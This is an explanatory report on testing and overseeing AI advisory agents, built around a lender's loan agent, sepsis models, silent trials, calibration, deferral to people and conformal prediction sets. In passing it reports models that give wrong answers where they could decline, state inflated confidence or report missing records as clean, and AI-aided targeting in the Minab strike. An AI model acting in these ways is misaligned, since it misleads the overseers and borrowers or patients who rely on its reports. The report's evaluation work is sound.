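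Accounts differ on the role of AI. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and can suggest targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that compressed timelines, heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, outdated intelligence, and misclassification of the site contributed to the strike.

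*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the opposing account. In it, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target lists. The compound was probably on a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also finds that a chatbot like Claude was apparently not decisive in selecting the target.

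Albergotti writes that Palantir has given no sign of wanting to take humans out of targeting decisions altogether. Anthropic has demanded that the Pentagon not use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Anthropic cited reports in a lawsuit against the Pentagon that the military had attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

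The Pentagon has published very little. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Investigators had already submitted their findings to the command in April. But by July military leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, three sources told CNN (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, carried by Egypt Independent, 2026). An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press reported (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, O'Connor reports.

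Both accounts include an out-of-date target record. They differ on whether AI made people less likely to notice it, and outsiders can't settle that without the investigation's findings. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. That would be true only of a system connected to recent images or the public web. A system that read only the target database would also have found the site listed as a naval base. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which "simply copies current military tasks" can speed up errors from unchallenged assumptions.

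### Why the person receiving the advice rarely notices

According to Albergotti, human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. However carefully they read the file, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

A loan officer has the same difficulty noticing missing data, because a missing figure usually contradicts nothing else on the screen, whereas a wrong one may. If the agent writes "no other debts found", the officer can't tell from those words whether the applicant has no other debts, the credit bureau failed to respond, or the debts are with a lender that doesn't report to the bureau.

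Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what people or software have done to it. If the lender's screen showed provenance, with dates, next to each fact, the officer could tell many of these situations apart.

| The agent's summary | Provenance and dates |
|---|---|
| Income €3,000 a month | Annual total divided by 12; no monthly payslips |
| No other debts found | Credit bureau did not respond at 10:42; no second attempt |
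| In permanent employment | Employer's letter written 14 months ago, retrieved today |

The employment entry needs both dates, because a 14-month-old letter would look new if the screen showed only when it was retrieved. A "last reviewed" date can also mislead. Staff repeatedly reviewed the building in Minab, and the entry stayed wrong. The most useful date is when somebody last observed the fact itself.

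Provenance covers only the data that reached the agent. The analyst's 2019 note was in an unconnected tool, so the target entry's history would not have included it. A list of relevant sources that the agent did not search would at least show the reviewer where to look. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person.

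Dates and source lists also take time to read, and an overseer with hundreds of cases may skip them. The data manager can instead set expiry rules before the agent goes into use. For example, the agent might have to request a new payslip if the latest is more than 60 days old, and make no recommendation until it arrives. US targeting doctrine includes target vetting, a step for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder describes it as optional and reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. An expiry rule would make such a check compulsory whenever the observations behind a target passed a set age.

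## Choosing and accepting a model

Once the data connections work, the lender has to choose a model, and its credit-risk analyst has to judge whether that model is good enough to use. She can draw on three kinds of evidence.

- A benchmark score gives a model's results on a fixed set of tasks that somebody else chose. It helps to cut a long list of models to two or three.
- Local accuracy is how often the model is right on the lender's own cases, using the lender's own data.
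- Benefit in the workflow is how much decisions or outcomes improve when people work with the model instead of without it.

A model could score highest on every benchmark and still misread the lender's scanned payslips. Even a model that flags every risky loan in the lender's files could improve nothing if the officers would have caught those loans without it.

The second and third kinds of evidence are scarce, even in medicine. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked for studies of 36 commercial devices that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the 131 studies it found were independent of the manufacturer. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, found almost no trials of generative and semi-autonomous systems on new patients.

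### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

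In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital with records of who developed sepsis, which happened in about 7% of stays. The AUC was 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and only 12% of its alerts were right, as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts. It gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity).

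For 10,000 patients, those rates work out as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 231 | 469 | 700 |
| No sepsis | 1,581 | 7,719 | 9,300 |
| Total | 1,812 | 8,188 | 10,000 |

About one in eight alerts is correct (231 of 1,812). If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 300 hours on them, and the model still misses 469 patients. Overall accuracy doesn't show these problems, since a program that never gave an alert would be correct for 93% of patients, compared with 79.5% for the model.

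The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. In a hospital where 2% of patients develop it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 66 true alerts and 1,666 false ones, so about one alert in 26 would be correct.

The same model's performance varied widely across other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a combined AUC of 0.65. Michigan's result was therefore fairly typical, but no hospital could have worked out its own AUC from the combined one.

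Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. It also addressed criticisms of the first version, which had used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some alerts probably gave them no new information.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It performed better than the old version at every site. To compare sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

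| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has the best AUC but not the most reliable alerts, because fewer of its patients develop sepsis. Michigan's 60% also excludes some cases. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

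The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, whereas the old one did not. This is closer to evidence of a benefit in the workflow, but the study did not measure whether fewer patients died. The hospitals were already using the alerts, which may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders form part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make its own prediction appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

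In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Who sets the cut-off

Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 60% to make the sites comparable. A hospital or lender that uses a model has to choose its own cut-off, and the right one depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Let p be the probability that a case is bad. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, or acting on a case that was fine. C_FN is the cost of a false negative, or failing to act on a bad one. Acting has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has one of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

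p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to p > p*, where

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the lender wants its agent to send risky small loans to an officer instead of paying them out. A check costs €40 in staff time and delay, and a default costs €1,000. If the officer would always catch the bad loan, missing it costs €960 more than checking it. The cut-off is then a default probability of 40 / (40 + 960) = 4%.

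But officers don't catch every bad loan. If they catch half, checking a bad loan saves an average of €460 after the cost of the check, and the cut-off rises to 40 / 500 = 8%. A default also harms the borrower, who may face debt collectors and lose access to credit. If the lender counts that harm as another €1,000 and assumes officers catch every bad loan, the cut-off falls to 40 / 2,000 = 2%.

Each cut-off produces a different amount of work. The example below uses invented figures, with 1,000 applications a month and 20 minutes per check.

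| What the lender assumes | Cut-off | Applications to check | Officer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own losses count; officers catch half | 8% | 60 | 20 |
| Only its own losses count; officers catch all | 4% | 150 | 50 |
| The borrower's harm counts too; officers catch all | 2% | 360 | 120 |

The analyst can use data to estimate how many bad loans officers catch, but not to decide how much a borrower's ruined credit record should weigh against an afternoon of an officer's time. That is a value judgement, and the head of lending, who answers for the results, should make it and sign it. Anyone who has loans checked when the chance of default reaches 4% is treating a missed default as 24 times as bad as a needless check, since 0.96 / 0.04 = 24, even if they never discussed how bad each error is.

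Staffing can also override the decision. If the lender chooses 2% but pays for only 20 hours of checks, officers will either skip most of the files or rush through them. Hospitals can reduce the workload by suppressing repeat sepsis alerts for the same patient for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this can't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The formula also assumes that the model's risk estimates are well calibrated, which the lender has to check on its own cases.

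### Running a silent trial

A silent trial measures a model's local accuracy before its output can influence anyone. This avoids the main weakness of testing a sepsis model whose alerts doctors already see.

1. Engineers freeze the model version, its settings, its instructions and the cut-off. The analyst writes down which results would permit release.
2. The engineers connect the agent to live applications and switch off its write access, so that it cannot pay out money or add notes to a case file.
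3. For each application, software records the data the agent retrieved, its steps, its advice and confidence, the time it took, and any failures. Loan officers decide as usual and see none of this. The software records their decisions as well.
4. As repayments and defaults come in, the analyst, who did not build the agent, matches them with the advice.
5. She compares the results with the pass marks, overall and for each customer group, and then releases the agent, sends it back for repair or rejects it. After a repair, the trial starts again with new applications.

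*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that prevented a serious mistake. Their team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on old images kept out of training. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while separate researchers recorded the model's predictions and later noted who had surgery.

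On these 523 kidneys the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

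The team had used the first trial's cases to repair and retrain the model, so it ran a second trial on 711 other kidneys. The model achieved an AUC of 0.91, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. The clinicians had agreed on a target of 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. In return, they accepted many false alarms; the model flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

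Some trials are less strict about who sees the output. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a test at Singapore General Hospital in which five nurses and five junior doctors finalised each decision before asking a chatbot. They then recorded whether its answer agreed with what they and the senior physician had decided. The chatbot could not affect that patient's care, but the participants could learn from its answer and apply it to the next patient. Agreement with a doctor is also weaker evidence than the patient's later outcome.

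Defaults take months to appear, so the lender's three-month trial can compare the agent's decisions with the officers' decisions and with early missed payments, but not with final outcomes. Applicants whom the officers refuse never get the chance to repay, so the trial can't show whether they would have. Researchers face the same gap with defendants whom judges keep in jail. With write access off, the trial shows what the agent would have tried to do but not how the payment system would have responded, so engineers need to test those actions separately on a copy of the system.

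Silent trials are becoming more common. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running them in pathology, cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. But there is no agreed standard for passing one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review led by the university's researchers found no formal guidelines and wide variation in methods. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, identify the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

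Until guidelines exist, deployers have to write their own pass marks. The lender's might be these.

- The agent sends officers at least 80% of the small loans that go on to miss a payment within six months.
- It sends them no more than 150 of every 1,000 applications, which is what they have time to check.
- It meets the 80% mark in every customer group large enough to measure.
- In 200 files that an officer checks by hand, the agent never reports a missing record as a clean one.

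If an agent passes, the lender knows that it is accurate locally but not whether officers will decide better with its advice. *AI as an intervention* makes the same distinction in medicine, where silent trials measure how a model behaves on real cases and randomised trials can measure its effect on patients. The lender could release the agent to half of its officers, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' defaults and refusals. The child protection trial did essentially this by giving only some staff access to an algorithm.

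### When a language model should decline to answer

A language model that reads loan files will get questions it cannot answer, and how it handles them matters as much as how many answers it gets right. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that declines to answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed a test that penalises wrong guesses (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its questions, currently 3,000 according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, cover specialist facts in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

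The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This fraction excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, which may be a small share of all questions.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

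Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how each model would handle 1,000 questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newer model, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
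| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score even though its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it has so few questions left to get wrong. It gives 210 more correct answers than Carbon and 75 more incorrect ones. Carbon is the better choice only if one wrong answer does more than 2.8 times as much harm as one right answer does good (210 / 75). A student looking for ideas would probably choose Fable. A lender whose officers might act on an invented lending rule could reasonably choose Carbon. The net score gives the harm and the good equal weight, which is also a value judgement.

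The lender can use these results to narrow its list, but not to make the final choice. The agent will work mostly from documents in the file, whereas the test measures how well models recall facts without documents. The analyst can run the same count on old loan files, removing the payslip or the credit report from some of them, to see how often each model reports the missing information and how often it guesses. She should use the settings the lender will pay for, because they affect the results. At medium effort, Carbon's hallucination rate is about 4% instead of 11%. On the latest version of Artificial Analysis's broader index of abilities, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

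### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers replace their models often. GPT-6 Astra was among the leading models in October, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists it as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra.

A newer version can be better overall but worse at the deployer's task. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points over its predecessor on the company's main index but lost 14 on one coding test, because it more often left key facts out of its answers. Those omissions could be the most important change in the release for an agent that summarises loan files. Carbon's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. The silent trial's results apply only to the version the lender tested, so an update reopens the decision to accept the model.

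The usual protection is a fixed version, which the supplier agrees not to change until the lender switches to another. The lender also keeps a set of past cases with known outcomes and runs every candidate version on them. The analyst should compare the versions case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old version is right on 920 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930. The new version may have corrected 50 errors and made 40 new ones. Officers who have learned where the old version goes wrong won't expect the new mistakes.

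If the new version passes, it can run silently on live applications alongside the old one, which continues to advise the officers. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they switched to the new version and ran the old one in the background. For updates to language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a silent run for high-risk uses. It suggests a limited rollout, with stopping criteria set in advance, where the output directly influences what users do.

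A lender can't fix the version indefinitely because suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so its contract needs to give it enough notice to repeat the tests. According to the framework, deployers also change their own instructions and documents, which can alter the advice even when the model stays the same. The framework cites a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to allow updates to clinical models under continuous monitoring with the rules of a trial, instead of testing a model once and freezing it. This approach suits systems that change every few weeks, but it requires staff to keep comparing results after the launch.

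Either approach requires a record of which version gave which advice. In the review of eye-imaging devices, only 27% of studies reported the version they tested, so a hospital could not tell from the rest whether the results applied to the product on sale.

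## Advice with a stated confidence, and when to hand a case to a person

Once the lender has accepted a version of the model, the agent starts advising loan officers. Each recommendation comes with a number, as in "approve, 90% likely to repay". Officers can use the number to decide which files to check closely, and the lender's software can use it to select which files to send to an officer. Both uses fail if the numbers are much higher than the agent's actual accuracy.

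### Calibration and accuracy

An agent is well calibrated if its advice is right as often as its stated confidence implies. In symbols, for every confidence level p,

P(advice is right | stated confidence = p) = p.

An analyst can check whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy by sorting past cases into bands of stated confidence and calculating how often the agent was right in each band. Plotting accuracy against stated confidence gives a reliability curve. As *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, a curve below the diagonal means the model is overconfident, and a curve above it means the model is underconfident.

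*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering models, asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on the questions with buried evidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79 | 2 | 75.0% | 0% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 86.0% | 33% |
| 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81% |

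The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is (2 × 75 + 3 × 52.7 + 118 × 17) / 123, or about 19 percentage points.

The analyst could remove most of the gap by recalibrating the agent so that the screen shows 81% wherever the model outputs 98%. But nearly every answer would then show 81%, and an officer couldn't tell which fifth to check. To identify those answers, the officer needs right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The AUC from the sepsis studies can measure it by comparing right and wrong answers instead of patients with and without sepsis.

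Accuracy is also a separate property. An agent that attaches "89%" to every application and is right on 89% of them is fairly accurate and perfectly calibrated, yet its AUC is 0.5. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly (82.7%), but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about half its calibration error (0.059 against 0.115). For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

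### Where the number comes from

There are three main ways to get a confidence score from a language model. Suppose the agent reads a monthly income of €3,000 from a payslip.

- Token probability: the model writes its answer in short pieces of text, called tokens, and assigns each a probability. A common score is their geometric mean, which does not penalise long answers. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, it is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.79.
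- Stated confidence: the lender's instructions ask the model for a percentage, and the model writes one.
- Agreement: the software asks the same question ten times. If €3,000 comes back seven times, the score is 0.7.

Measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree takes ten times as many answers, and it gives a perfect score to a mistake the model makes every time. The confidence a model states may hardly vary. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

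Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer, which helps to explain why researchers disagree about the best method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used answers from five open models to four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability with different text in front of it. With only the bare question in front, token probability had an average AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the AUC for token probability rose to 0.76, and the average token-probability score rose from 0.15 to 0.73.

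When Kim and Kang compared methods by calibration error instead of AUC, a different method performed better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. This happened mostly with small models, but also with four larger ones. If a supplier claims that one method is better calibrated, a lender should therefore ask how the supplier measured calibration.

The best method also depends on the task. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models on detecting unsafe or invented content and found that token scores worked better than stated confidence when false alarms had to be very rare. Using stated confidence with false alarms limited to 1%, models that reasoned before answering caught only 15.5% of the cases they should have caught.

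*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on 583 medical cases. Some methods based on stated confidence did better on two of the three datasets but fell well behind on the third, which came from licensing exams. Sixteen of the methods need access to the model's internal values, so a lender that rents a closed model could use only the other eleven.

Ren and colleagues also revealed each case in stages, from 1% of the information to all of it. A diagnosis can fit everything the patient has mentioned so far and still be wrong, as in their example of a confident diagnosis of appendicitis made before the patient mentions five bouts of diarrhoea a day. Their method, MedConf, retrieves the typical symptoms of the suspected disease and counts how many the patient has reported, contradicted or not mentioned. With one model and dataset, its AUC was 0.13 higher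 than the average of the other methods. The lender could apply the same idea by capping the agent's confidence whenever the file lacks a credit report.

Confidence is harder to estimate for an agent than for a single answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points to errors that compound from step to step and to uncertainty from outside tools. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the advice, the advice has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of being right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three overestimated the real success rate. The scores were still useful for ranking cases, but they needed recalibration before anyone could read them as probabilities.

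### Declining cases below a cut-off

Ranking is enough for the simplest form of escalation, known as abstention or selective prediction. The agent decides a case only if its confidence reaches a cut-off, and passes every other case to a person. With a higher cut-off, the agent decides fewer cases but gets a smaller share of them wrong, if its confidence discriminates well. These results are an invented example for 1,000 of the lender's small loans.

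| Cut-off | Agent decides | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Files for officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 68 | 7.6% | 100 |
| 85% | 750 | 35 | 4.7% | 250 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 500 |

The best row depends on how serious each kind of error is and how many files officers have time to review. If the agent's confidence had an AUC of 0.5, the error rate would stay at about 11% however many files it passed on.

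The table doesn't show what officers do with the files they receive. Researchers who simulate abstention usually assume that people decide these cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They chose 28 model predictions, nearly all of them wrong. One group of clinicians saw such predictions, and another saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Both groups had first diagnosed other patients without AI.

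| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms, where the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, where it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Abstention prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without AI. The 35% rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had passed a check on what the message meant. The researchers knew that most of the predictions they chose to hide were wrong. A real agent has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong from its confidence, so it would probably hide fewer of its mistakes.

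An officer at the lender could similarly take "no recommendation" to mean "no problem found". A message that gives the reason, such as "the credit bureau did not respond", might prevent this, but the trial did not test one.

### Handing over the cases a person does better

A confidence cut-off takes no account of who receives the case. Learning to defer does, by also estimating where the available person is likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions: a classifier that makes predictions, and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. If the expert's time costs nothing, the rejector should hand over case x when

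P(expert is right | x) > P(classifier is right | x).

The least certain case is therefore not always the one to hand over. Suppose the lender receives 200 applications of two kinds, and the officers have time for 100.

| | Agent is right | Officer is right | Gain from handing over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants who live on short contracts | 55% | 50% | 5 fewer right decisions |
| 100 applicants whose employer is laying people off | 80% | 95% | 15 more right decisions |

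A confidence cut-off would send the officers the short-contract files, because the agent's confidence is lower on them. The officers would decide 50 of these correctly and the agent 80 of the others, for a total of 130. If the officers took the other files instead, they would decide 95 correctly and the agent 55, for a total of 150. The agent would decide 135 correctly if it kept all 200 files, so in this example the cut-off does worse than no escalation.

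The officer does better on the second group because she can phone the employer or may have read the local news. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives a medical example, in which the AI has only a chest X-ray while the doctor may also have the patient's records. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this makes the rejector's task hard, because the rejector has to pick the cases where the extra information matters without having that information.

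To train a rejector, the lender needs past cases with the agent's advice, the officer's own decision and the true outcome. A silent trial collects the advice and the decision for every application, but the outcome is missing for applicants the officers refused.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a learned rejector with a rule that kept cases above 50% confidence and sent the rest to a random expert. The learned rejector was more accurate and struck a better balance between errors and the cost of consulting people. But the experts were three groups of people who had labelled images, and the researchers gave each group an artificial speciality by adding errors to its labels outside that speciality. Real officers' strengths are probably less distinct and harder to learn.

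*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that the traditional method also assumes the expert's ability stays the same. If the officer who understood layoffs leaves, a rejector trained on her decisions will keep sending files involving layoffs to her replacement.

### Conformal prediction: a set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a person a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, even a badly calibrated one. Suppose the lender's model estimates each applicant's probabilities of paying on time, paying late and defaulting. The standard version, split conformal prediction, takes five steps.

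1. The analyst sets aside n past cases that played no part in training and whose outcomes she knows. These are the calibration cases. Here n = 999.
2. She chooses an acceptable error rate, α. Here α = 0.1, so the set should contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time.
3. For each calibration case, she calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what really happened. If a borrower defaulted and the model had put the chance of default at 30%, the score is 0.7.
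4. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Since 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, the cut-off is the 900th score.
5. For each new applicant, the software calculates the same score for all three outcomes and puts every outcome at or below the cut-off into the set.

If the 900th score is 0.80, an outcome enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 20%.

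| Applicant | On time | Late | Default | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 5% | 2% | On time |
| B | 62% | 30% | 8% | On time, late |
| C | 45% | 30% | 25% | On time, late, default |

The guarantee follows from counting. Together with the 999 calibration scores, the score of a new applicant's true outcome makes 1,000. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 1,000th. In 900 of those ranks it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true outcome with a probability of 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. Exchangeability is the only assumption, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*.

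The lender might let the agent decide whenever the set contains one outcome, as for applicant A, and escalate the rest. The agent could then be wrong on more than 10% of the cases it decides, because the 90% is an average over all sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants get a set with one outcome, and 80 of those sets are wrong. The other 400 get larger sets, and 20 of those miss the true outcome. The guarantee holds, since 900 sets contain the true outcome, but the agent is wrong on 13% of the cases it decides.

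Subgroups have the same problem. If 5% of applicants default, the sets could leave out "default" for all of those applicants and still be right 95% of the time. They could also fail mostly for one small group of customers. The analyst can calculate a separate cut-off for each group or outcome, but she needs enough cases in each. With α = 0.1, the formula gives no usable cut-off for fewer than nine cases, and a cut-off based on nine would be very unstable. For comparison, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, which examined skin-lesion predictions across patient groups, used about 500 calibration cases in total.

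The guarantee also lapses when new cases stop resembling the old ones. If interest rates rise and more borrowers fall behind, the lender's sets may be right only 80% of the time, and the officers' screens will look the same. Each calibration case must come from a different person if the agent will be judging different people. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that treating several coughs from one patient as independent cases can make coverage misleading. A lender that counted five loans to one customer as five cases would run the same risk.

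Even a set that contains the right answer may not help much. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared three conformal methods with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A plain set also doesn't show how likely each answer is. If applicant C's chance of default were 60% instead of 25%, the officer could see the same three words. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a set is "underdefined".

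### What people do with sets and scores

Cresswell and colleagues ran an early randomised trial of whether these sets help people. They gave each of 450 members of the public one of three tasks. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets. Both kinds of advice contained the right answer about equally often. The table shows the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

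| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 83% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Judging the emotion in Reddit comments | 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in Wikipedia sentences | 91% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The sets helped people on every task, but on the second and third tasks people with sets still did worse than the model alone, so adding a person was not always justified. On Reddit comments, they scored 59% and the model scored 67%. Participants also saw the correct answer after each response, so they could learn when to trust the sets, whereas a loan officer has to wait months for that information.

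*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024), another large online experiment, found a smaller benefit. On easy images, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than people shown the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. The sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images unlike the model's usual data, where the mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

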